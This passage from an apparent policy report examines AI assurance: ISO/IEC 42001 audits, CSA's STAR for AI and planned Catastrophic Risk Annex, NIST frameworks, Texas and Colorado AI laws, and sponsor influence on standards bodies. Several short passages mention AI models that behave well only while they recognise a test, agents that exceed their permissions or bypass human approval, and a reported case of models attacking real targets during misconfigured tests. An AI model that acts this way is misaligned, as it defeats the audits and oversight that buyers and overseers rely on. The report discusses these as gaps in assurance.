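ISO and IEC write ISO/IEC 42001 but do not certify anyone. Independent certification bodies, most of them private companies, do the audits. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks that a certification body is competent and impartial, partly by watching its auditors at work. It assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard that adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies assess one another under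 international agreements, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in others.

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes through a two-stage audit. The auditors first read its documents and decide whether it is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the documented procedures. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system, and they carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

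The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) describes STAR Certification for cloud services as an "extension to scope" of an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. Its AI programme works in a similar way, with the same auditors checking CSA's controls alongside the ISO requirements, which costs a company less than two separate audits. In the SOC 2 route, accountants follow their profession's standards and CSA's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026). They issue a report that includes their opinion and can cover how controls worked over several months.

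CSA has more roles in its programme than ISO has in certification to ISO/IEC 42001. CSA writes the controls, publishes the guidance for auditors, runs the registry and collects a fee for each certificate.

### What a certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that outside auditors found a working management system within a stated scope. They also saw evidence, in the samples they checked, that the organisation followed its own rules. The scope can be narrower than a buyer expects, such as a single product or division.

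The certificate does not show how often an attacker can fool the system, or whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The product may also change more often than auditors review it. A developer could replace the model behind an agent several times between annual audits, and the auditors might look only at how the company approved one of those changes.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Anthropic in October 2025 among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry. The following July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real targets during misconfigured tests. This doesn't prove that the certificate was wrong, since the tests may have been outside its scope and a sound management system can still sometimes fail. But a customer would have been mistaken to read the certificate as a promise about how the models would behave.

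A management system is still useful after such a failure. A company that keeps logs and has put someone in charge of incidents is more likely to find out what its model did and prevent a repeat. A buyer can treat the certificate as some evidence of these practices and ask separately for product test results, such as those from attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

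CSA now plans to audit protections against events that cause large-scale, irreversible harm to society, such as people losing control of an AI system. Its CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit for AI security and safety that also looks after the AARM specification, is preparing a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the AI Controls Matrix that would cover these events.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports work on AI safety, funds the project. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* names two CSA executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, as project leaders. They are working with specialists in AI safety, cyber security and national security. Because the funding is charitable, the project does not depend on AI companies for its budget, although CSA could later earn fees from certificates that use the new controls.

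The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) sets out four phases:

- June to September 2026: describe the main scenarios and turn them into controls, for example on limits to autonomy, access to tools and containment.
- October to December 2026: write test procedures, so that different assessors can judge the same control consistently.
- January to June 2027: try the controls in pilot assessments with AI laboratories, other companies and cloud providers, and train assessors.
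- July to December 2027: publish the first registry entries and a report on how organisations compare.

Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted after the April announcement that CSA had not documented any specific control text. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still said its experts would develop the controls. By then it had published the project's aims, timetable and several examples of what an assessor might test, but no controls, pass marks or pilot results. The project page lists the drafting period as 2026–2027, so the first phase may run past its original September deadline.

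The examples are closer to tests of a system's behaviour than most of CSA's current audit steps are. An assessor might press an emergency stop during a simulated incident and measure whether the agent halts. Another of CSA's examples, that nobody can bypass human approval, would be much harder to verify. A successful bypass proves that the control has failed, but testers who find none may have missed the right method. A model that recognises the test could also behave well until it is over. The pilots will be more informative if CSA reports the failures and any controls that assessors could not judge consistently.

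### Who pays for the audit

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor hopes to be rehired each year, and a client that fails may look for someone more lenient. Auditors do have a reputation to protect, and a certification body that passes everyone could lose its accreditation. But losing a client costs the firm money immediately, while the damage from a lax audit may never be discovered.

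The accreditation rules deal with some of this conflict. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body from selling advice on management systems, because it would end up auditing its own recommendations. Someone outside the audit team must also make the final decision on the certificate. Accountants follow different independence rules, which permit some advisory work if the client's managers make the decisions.

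The cybersecurity firm Coalfire offers to help companies with STAR for AI, from "initial readiness assessments and control implementation guidance" to the attestation audit. A firm that knows a client's systems can work faster, and it may use separate teams for advising and auditing. But an auditor who finds a serious weakness may have to tell the client that a colleague's advice was poor.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also gains when more companies seek certificates. It charges certificate fees on top of the auditor's bill, with a 20% discount for corporate members, and uses the fees to fund the STAR programme. Its *Code of Practice for Assessment Firms Offering STAR* (2025) is a guide to help auditors "effectively upsell STAR services to clients". Despite the title, CSA's description of the guide covers only sales pitches, bundled offers and marketing tips, and doesn't mention rules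 of conduct.

CSA gives its "Trusted Cloud Provider" mark to corporate members that volunteer for CSA and employ someone who holds its cloud security qualification. The mark therefore depends partly on a company's relationship with CSA, but in Zendesk's registry entry it appears beside the company's security assessments.

The programme needs funding, and these fees do not show that CSA or its auditors have passed a company that should have failed. The registry is little evidence either way, because CSA lists companies once they have met the requirements. Outsiders would learn more if CSA also published how many applicants failed, how many certificates it withdrew, and how often a second auditor reached the same result.

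The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

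The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment alone mattered. A second team can also measure smoke from a chimney more easily than judge whether a company's AI policy is adequate. But a second auditor could recheck some of CSA's controls. For example, the auditor could repeat the €5,000 payment test on a sample of certified purchasing agents, and CSA could pay for this from the certificate fees it already collects.

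## How voluntary guidance enters products, contracts and law

A company can choose whether to seek a certificate, but guidance can also affect companies that never chose to follow it. A supplier may build the guidance into a tool, a customer may ask about it, or a legislature may name it in a statute.

### Tools, buyers and insurers

Voluntary guidance probably enters products most quickly through software. Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing AI applications, has a preset for OWASP's LLM list. A developer who selects it gets simulated attacks based on the list without reading OWASP's text. When OWASP's volunteers add or drop an entry, they can therefore affect what developers test for. But each toolmaker decides how to turn the advice into a test. Two products could both advertise coverage of the list's "excessive agency" entry even if one tries a single forbidden payment and the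 other tries hundreds of variations.

A large buyer can make guidance a condition of sale. The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire gives a purchasing department ready-made questions about AI controls, and Zendesk's public registry entry shows the kind of answers a supplier gives. If the contract repeats the supplier's answers as promises, a false answer may be a breach of contract. Contracts between companies are rarely public, so it is hard to know how often buyers have rejected a supplier because of an answer.

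The clearest link with insurance is AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents whose certificates also appear in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry. The firm behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines the standard with audits and insurance. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage, so it has a financial reason, which an ordinary auditor lacks, to keep the audit strict. General insurers keep most of their pricing rules confidential, so it is less clear whether they offer better terms to companies that follow OWASP's or NIST's guidance.

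Governments are also large buyers. Since October 2014 the British government has required suppliers for some of its contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic security measures such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The scheme is still voluntary for most other companies. In September 2023 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, building on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Companies that want to sell to the state therefore have good reason to know the framework, though the order did not require every supplier to follow it.

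Banks may meet similar expectations from their supervisors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early in NIST's work on agents, to help shape standards before these influenced procurement and supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has written its own framework for examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. In its example, a basic agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework leaves much to examiners' judgement, but banks that expect questions about their agents will probably prepare for them.

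Companies can also make public commitments. CREST, an industry body for cyber security firms, launched an AI Charter in July 2026 for firms that use AI in services such as penetration testing, where they attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Signatories promise to tell clients when they use AI, keep reviewable records, and leave qualified people in charge (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*). The 73 founding signatories make up about 10% of CREST's members.

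The charter is a signed pledge, and nobody yet independently checks whether signatories keep it. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that the industry must quickly develop standards that outsiders can assess. CREST also hopes that self-regulation will make "regulation less necessary", a common motive for writing voluntary rules. Lawmakers would have more reason to accept that argument if CREST published the results of such assessments.

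### NIST's framework and its successor

Congress asked NIST for the AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 after consulting companies, universities, civil society groups and other agencies. It has four functions. A company with a purchasing agent might use them like this:

- Govern: adopt a policy on agents and make a named manager responsible for this one.
- Map: describe what the agent is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, such as a payment to a fake supplier.
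- Measure: test how often those things happen and keep the results.
- Manage: decide which risks to reduce first, act on them, and be ready to switch the agent off.

The functions contain 72 subcategories, which describe results and leave the method to the company. One calls for the company to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. Reviewing the agent's payments weekly or having a person approve each one could both fit that description. NIST sets no pass marks and does not certify anyone. In July 2024 it added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to twelve risks of systems that produce text, images and other content.

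On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order from the autumn. As the OCC explains, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so the framework is not limited to systems that outperform people.

According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), NIST's draft update keeps the framework's four functions and 72 subcategories, and companies that already use version 1.0 will not need to change much. The draft gives more attention to agents and generative AI, explains more clearly which organisation does what, and emphasises the benefits of AI more. NIST is accepting comments until 8 February 2027.

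The draft responds partly to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Taxpayer funding gives NIST some protection from commercial pressure, but a president can direct its work. Nobody has that power over OWASP's volunteers, who moved misinformation up their own list in 2026.

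### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the center's new initials, CAISSI. The initiative is a programme of work and, unlike the framework, does not itself give companies practices to follow.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a program with three parts. NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards so that industry can write the missing ones. It also works with developers of open protocols to remove obstacles to connecting agents, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects. Finally, NIST does its own research on how agents prove their identity and how to test their security.

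In the first months, companies could answer a request for information on agent security by 9 March, register for listening sessions by 20 March, and comment on a paper about agents' identity and permissions by 2 April. In the request, NIST (2026) asked developers, users of agents and security researchers for concrete examples and case studies. Anyone could reply, but a large developer has more examples to offer than a small firm, and more staff to write them up. Companies have no vote on what NIST uses from the replies, but they gain influence by supplying evidence and wording.

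NIST also hopes the initiative will help in "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". This is an ordinary aim for a national agency, but it is hard to reconcile with the WTO principle that the process for developing international standards should not favour particular countries. The conflict will matter more if NIST's guidelines become the first drafts of ISO and IEC standards.

NIST has since published several documents on agents and AI incidents, some of them through other programmes:

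- In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued their ten practices for incidents involving agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that they are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially before release.
- Later that month, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued a series of posts on how to identify agents and control what they may do.
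- On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. They discussed gaps in preparation for AI incidents and who should do what when one occurs.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a new index for attacks on agents. Comments close on 18 December.

These documents give companies a common vocabulary and some advice, but none is a finished set of requirements that an auditor could apply to a purchasing agent.

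### When following a framework is a legal defence

American states let companies use compliance with security frameworks as a legal defence before they began regulating AI. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cyber security. Texas and Colorado adapted the idea to AI, but only the Texas provision is in force.

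The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. It forbids certain uses of AI, such as in systems designed to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general enforces it, and penalties range from $10,000 for a correctable violation to $200,000 for one that is not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

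Under the act, a court may not hold a company liable if the company discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- someone who believes there has been a violation tells the company;
- the company finds it through testing, including simulated attacks;
- the company finds it by following a state agency's guidelines;
- the company finds it through an internal review, and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk.

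Law firms describe the role of NIST's framework in the Texas AI act differently. Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance with the framework as a defence by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a defence for companies that discover their own violations. The act's wording supports the narrower reading, because compliance appears only as a condition attached to the internal review.

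Suppose a recruitment firm in Texas follows NIST's profile, and one of its managers sets up an AI system to reject older applicants. The firm can use the defence if an internal review finds this, but following the profile would not be enough by itself if the attorney general's investigators find it first. A firm that found the problem through testing could use the defence without following any framework.

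Other parts of the act may also reduce how often companies need the defence. The act presumes that a company took reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and it gives the company 60 days after a formal notice to correct a violation. Its ban on discrimination covers only intentional discrimination, so a system that unintentionally rejects more older applicants would not violate it on that ground alone. The defence still gives a company some legal reason to adopt NIST's profile, but a good testing programme might protect it just as well.

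The act does not name ISO/IEC 42001. A company could argue that the standard counts as another recognised framework, but a court might have to decide. The act refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change part of the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature.

According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies using AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. LawFuel describes these programmes as aligned with either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

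The Colorado act was due to apply from 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a repeal on 14 May. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the replacement removes the risk management duty and the affirmative defences. A working group set up by the governor had proposed the new law, and the legislature adopted its text almost word for word.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, describes some safeguards itself. If an AI system contributes to a decision to reject a job applicant, the employer must explain the decision in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can also ask for human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply default to the system's output. Applicants can read this definition of human review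 for free, whereas they would have to pay to read ISO/IEC 42001. But if the definition works poorly, the legislature will have to pass another law to change it.

These duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Other laws refer to standards without offering a defence. A 2025 Montana law requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy that considers guidance such as NIST's framework. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The EU's presumption of conformity differs from all of these American provisions because it attaches to a specific standard that the European Commission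 has checked and cited.

### One risk in five texts

A company with customers in several countries may have to describe the same safeguard under several frameworks. The table compares how five texts address an agent with too many permissions.

| Text | Where the risk appears | What the company could do about its purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | "Excessive agency" | Remove tools and permissions the agent does not need; have a person approve high-impact actions |
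| OWASP's agentic list | Entries on tool misuse and on abuse of identity and privilege | Give the agent its own identity, with narrow and temporary access |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Control AIS-11, on security boundaries for agents | Approve a list of permitted actions, enforce it technically and check the logs |
| NIST's framework, version 1.0 | Several subcategories, including those on human oversight, security and switching off a system | Document who oversees the agent, test its security and make sure someone can stop it |
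| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on intended use, monitoring and event logs | Define what the agent is for, keep its use within that purpose and record what it does |

All five support limiting what an agent does, but none sets a maximum payment. A company that lets its agent spend up to €1,000, enforces the limit in the payment system and keeps good logs would have useful evidence for each.

OWASP's entry, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in how directly they address an agent's access rights. An engineer who reads OWASP's entry learns that an agent that only pays invoices should not have access to contracts. A manager could follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 carefully without seeing that advice in those words. Both NIST and ISO/IEC cover access rights more fully in their general security texts, so a company that uses only their AI documents could miss some of that guidance.

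AIS-11 is mainly about preventing a forbidden payment, whereas NIST's subcategory on switching off a system helps after the agent has started to misbehave. A crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, might reasonably link the two because both limit an agent. But a company that treated the link as proof that they are equivalent could have an emergency stop and no payment limit.

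A good crosswalk therefore needs to show how closely two items match. The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 does this by separating full from partial coverage. Someone also has to keep the tables current. Comparing every pair among five texts directly takes ten tables, and a new edition of one text can affect four of them.

### MOSAIC and the cost of overlap

Overlapping guidance makes extra work for anyone who has to answer several questionnaires about the same payment limit, and for engineers who have to choose between frameworks. In SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), Rob T. Lee, the training organisation's head of research, said students who asked which framework to follow got different answers from sources they respected.

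SANS also links fragmentation to real incidents, but its figures do not measure that link. In its survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches connected with skills gaps. Teams could lack these skills even if there were only one framework. A better estimate would count the hours companies spend on duplicate answers, or the mistakes they make because two frameworks conflict.

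Seven organisations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) at a meeting in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 April 2026 to coordinate their guidance. They were OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, the Center for Internet Security, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The OWASP AI Exchange called the meeting and SANS co-hosted it. Members of the International Telecommunication Union and the Aspen Institute also attended.

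MOSAIC's members want to share their plans and agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, rather than write another framework. Agreeing on a definition of risk could be difficult because ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act already define it differently. The members would have to settle whose harm counts or let each body keep its own definition.

The group's first output was an OWASP AI Exchange taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participants' texts. The AI Exchange released it in beta on OpenCRE, an open-source site where users can start from one control and find related passages in other texts. This should help engineers find the relevant texts faster, but they will still have to read them to see whether one safeguard satisfies them all.

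NIST's presence in MOSAIC is useful because American states and agencies already refer to its framework. ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI were not among MOSAIC's founders, although some of their standards have greater legal or commercial force. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, provides a partial link to European standards work because he also co-edits the EU's AI security standard. MOSAIC says it is open to any "mature initiative" that works seriously on AI security, which means someone will have to decide which initiatives are mature. The founders held their first meeting by invitation.

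MOSAIC also cannot make a member change its text. It can probably remove accidental differences, such as two names for the same attack. Disagreements over whether the developer or the customer should pay for a safeguard will be harder to settle, because the members' supporters may have money at stake.

### Adoption and fewer incidents

Most available figures on voluntary guidance measure interest or adoption. OWASP counts people who joined its project on LinkedIn, CREST counts signatures, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists companies that met its requirements. These figures can be evidence that guidance is spreading, but a company could appear in all three and still give its AI purchasing agent too much access.

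To find out whether guidance reduces incidents, researchers would have to compare companies that follow it with similar companies that do not. No published study seems to do this for AI security or safety guidance. Companies do not report every incident, and a public database may not record which framework the victim used or how many similar systems ran without trouble. NIST's workshop listed monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work. If the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed incident exchange also recorded which controls were in place, it could supply some of the missing data.

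According to the British government, organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance than those without. But the companies that choose to get certified may have been more careful from the start. For example, suppose careful companies make 8 claims a year for every 1,000 policies and careless ones make 100. If all the careful companies and none of the careless ones got certified, certified companies would make 92% fewer claims even if certification changed nothing.

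Cyber Essentials probably has some real effect. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known vulnerabilities in small companies' networks that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly protected against nearly all of them. The researchers compared the same kinds of network with and without the controls, so the result doesn't depend on which companies choose to apply for certification. The study cannot show how well certified companies maintain the controls during the rest of the year.

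AI guidance may not work as well as Cyber Essentials, because software updates can close known holes but can't reliably stop prompt injection. Researchers could still test some of the recommended controls in a similar way, for instance by attacking the same purchasing agent with and without a payment limit. To measure the effect of a whole framework, an insurer could offer free help with it to a randomly chosen half of its interested customers, then compare losses in the two groups. The insurer would need many customers or several years of data, because serious failures by AI agents may be rare.

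## Rules meant to keep sponsors from steering the content

Once a contract or a law refers to a piece of guidance, a company can gain a lot by influencing its wording. A sponsor has at least seven ways to try:

- Choosing topics: it pays for work on the problem that its product solves.
- Supplying the first draft: it offers a finished text, which other people then edit.
- Supplying staff time: it pays employees to do work that unpaid volunteers have no time for.
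- Voting: it holds a seat, or asks its employees to take part in an open vote.
- Editing: it gets "must" changed to "should", or adds a feature that its product already has.
- Controlling publication: it delays or blocks a text that would hurt its sales.
- Influencing how products are presented: it gets its product listed, or advertises its connection with the body.

Industry bodies have rules against several of these, but a rule that closes one route usually leaves others open.

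### Payment and editing

The GenAI Security Project, which publishes OWASP's AI risk lists, offers Gold and Silver sponsorship. According to the project's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get their logo on the website and in every publication, their own page, joint webinars and access to the project's media partners. The terms state that sponsorship "does not impact project governance", so sponsors get publicity but no vote. CoSAI's Premier Sponsors, by contrast, also get a seat on its technical committee.

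OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021) bars projects from holding bank accounts or signing contracts with companies. All money has to pass through the OWASP Foundation, so people outside the project have a record of who paid.

Sponsors could still affect the choice of topics. Their money covers operations, outreach and education, but also particular initiatives, such as data gathering and research into simulated attacks on language models. If sponsors paid for research on attacks that their products detect, and nobody paid for research on simpler designs that need no extra product, the published guidance would favor detection even if no sponsor edited the text. Sponsorship can also make guidance more neutral by funding good incident data, which is expensive to collect. In 2026, OWASP used such data as a check on its own voters.

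The separation also applies more to sponsors' payments than to their staff. In March, OWASP published statements from six new sponsors, and four of them (Fujitsu, NeuralTrust, Capsule and Straiker) openly mentioned their own contributions to the project. The project wants expert contributors, but a sponsor has little need to buy the right to edit if its staff can already propose changes for free.

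The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) makes a similar promise in its sponsored research papers, which usually state that sponsors have no added influence on the content and no editing rights. Several of its survey reports also disclose that the sponsor paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. Such a sponsor can influence the results without editing the report, because the questions determine which problems the respondents discuss.

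CSA's CSAI Foundation is a harder case. On 4 August 2026 it launched an AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which works on protecting, monitoring, containing and recovering data and systems that AI agents might damage. The centre's "lead benefactor" is Rubrik, a company that sells backup and data recovery software and also joined the foundation as a member.

A centre for recovery will publish advice on recovery even if its sponsor, Rubrik, has no control over its papers. The foundation calls itself independent and may well give Rubrik no such control. Recovery is a sensible subject, since no company can prevent every failure by an agent. But if no company pays for a similar centre on giving agents fewer permissions, readers could get the impression that backup software matters more. Coefficient Giving also chose a subject when it funded CSA's work on catastrophic risks, but it has no product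 to sell.

### Declaring an interest

OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) tells everyone who takes part in OWASP's activities to declare actual and perceived conflicts and to step away from related discussions and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude many of the best-informed authors. For example, an engineer whose employer sells prompt filters could not help write the entry on prompt injection.

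The policy's detailed procedure is much narrower. It covers directors, senior officers, employees and members of committees with board-delegated powers. They must disclose a financial interest in any company or person that has, or is negotiating, a transaction or arrangement with OWASP. The person explains the interest, then leaves the meeting while the others decide whether it is a conflict. If it is, they look for a better deal elsewhere, and the minutes record who disclosed what and how the others voted.

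That procedure would work well for a director whose company wants to sell OWASP a new website, but it helps little when a volunteer recommends a type of product their employer sells. The volunteer holds none of the listed positions, and the employer may have no deal with OWASP. The general duty to declare a conflict still applies, but the policy does not require OWASP to publish the declaration, so readers of a risk list may never see it.

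A more useful rule for technical guidance would require authors to list their employer and any relevant products beside their names. They could still write the guidance, but someone without the same interest would make the final decision on passages affected by that interest. Readers would still have to judge how much the interest had affected the advice, and most know less about the subject than the author.

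### How steel companies packed a meeting

Limits on votes and seats address a more direct form of influence. CoSAI, for example, allows each organisation at most one voting seat on its technical committee. OWASP's project policy treats leadership as personal, so an employer cannot hand the position to another employee when a leader changes jobs. Every project must have two to five leaders, but the policy does not limit how many can work for the same company. National voting in JTC 21 has a similar gap, because one company can have staff in several countries' delegations.

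The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* shows what can happen when a body counts individual votes and has no such limit. The Court's opinion, available on the legal website Justia, gives a detailed account.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, wrote the most influential electrical code in the United States. Many state and local governments turned it into law with little or no change, and many insurers would not cover buildings that didn't comply with it. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubes, called conduit. In 1980 a company called Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit. The company asked the association to approve plastic as well.

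One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit.

Together they recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied Tube. The recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal.

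The members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, plastic would have won by 390 to 164, assuming all of them voted against it and everyone else would have voted the same way. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which let the result stand because the steel companies had not broken any rules, although they had circumvented them.

Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in a tall building. But the jury also found that Allied Tube had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which was tripled under the Act to $11.4 million.

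Allied Tube argued that it was immune. American courts protect companies that campaign together for a new law, even if their aim is to hurt a competitor. Allied Tube said that influencing the association was a way of influencing governments, since they routinely adopted its code. The trial judge accepted this argument, but an appeals court rejected it.

In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against Allied Tube by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote that the association was a private body with no official authority from any government, and that many of its decision-makers could profit from keeping a competitor out. Allied Tube could lobby legislatures and argue against plastic before the association with accurate scientific evidence, but it could not expect immunity if it filled the decision-making body with people who shared its economic interest.

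The Court also rejected Allied Tube's defence that it had kept to the rules. Brennan wrote that an association cannot validate its members' anticompetitive behaviour "simply by adopting rules that fail to provide such safeguards", so weak rules do not protect the companies that exploit them.

Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He pointed out that if legislatures wrote the electrical code themselves, the same companies could jointly testify against plastic without antitrust risk. He also complained that the majority's test, which depended on the "context and nature" of each activity, gave lower courts too little guidance. The majority admitted that the case was a close one. It ruled only on immunity and did not set general rules for when influencing a private standard breaks antitrust law.

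The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The packed vote therefore helped keep the product out of the code for at least three years.

### What antitrust policies now require

The case gives companies good reason to be careful when they vote on a standard, and standards bodies good reason to warn them. OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* (2025), in force since 16 December 2025, forbids directors from making agreements that would favour particular companies in the market. Directors must also keep OWASP's strategy and contracts free of such favouritism and may not share confidential information in a way that breaks competition law. At the start of each board meeting, someone reads out a statement that the directors come from "many competing organizations", must keep to the published agenda,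 and must withdraw from discussions and votes where they have a conflict of interest.

This policy applies to OWASP's directors, but volunteers write and vote on OWASP's risk lists. A broader draft, OWASP's *Antitrust, Anti Corruption, and Competition Policy (DRAFT WIP)*, would also cover project leaders, contributors and staff. It would forbid preferential treatment in exchange for a sponsorship and tell leaders and contributors to avoid gifts, payments or influence from vendors. The 2025 policy remains in force until the board replaces it.

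Neither text would clearly stop a company from packing one of OWASP's open votes. These policies mainly address agreements between competitors, and a seller of prompt filters could ask 200 employees to vote for prompt injection as the top risk without making any such agreement. The antitrust case against that seller would also be weaker than the case against Allied Tube, because OWASP's list ranks risks and does not exclude anyone's product.

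OWASP would need its own voting rule to deal with this. It could count one vote per employer, though that would give a bank with hundreds of affected engineers the same weight as a two-person start-up. A waiting period between joining and voting would have kept out the steel companies' recruits, but it would also exclude newcomers with something useful to say. Publishing voters' employers would be simpler and would let outsiders recalculate the ranking without any one company's votes.

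### Licences, patents and the first draft

Open licences give a sponsor less control over publication. OWASP's policy requires open-source licences for code and Creative Commons or similar open licences for documents, so anyone can copy the material and continue it under another name. If a sponsor persuaded a project to remove an embarrassing passage, other people could keep publishing the old version. But they could not call it OWASP's current advice, and most buyers look for the well-known name.

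Creative Commons licences cover copyright but not patents. A company could therefore contribute a freely licensed description of how to check an agent's payments, hold a patent on the method, and later demand a fee from anyone who followed the description. OWASP asks contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their work, but its project policy does not require them to give up patent claims. CoSAI offers more protection because its contributors promise not to enforce such patents.

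ISO and IEC ask patent holders whether they will license relevant patents for free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a holder refuses both, the standard must not depend on the patent. The licensing terms stop a company from licensing a patent to companies it favors while refusing its rivals, although a "reasonable" fee can still be a burden for a small software firm.

None of these terms removes the advantage of writing the first draft. *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in August that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the research institute TII had developed a specification called TRACE and given it to the Linux Foundation. TRACE is meant to give outsiders evidence they can verify about running AI agents. AMD and Intel both make processors with protected areas that can produce such evidence.

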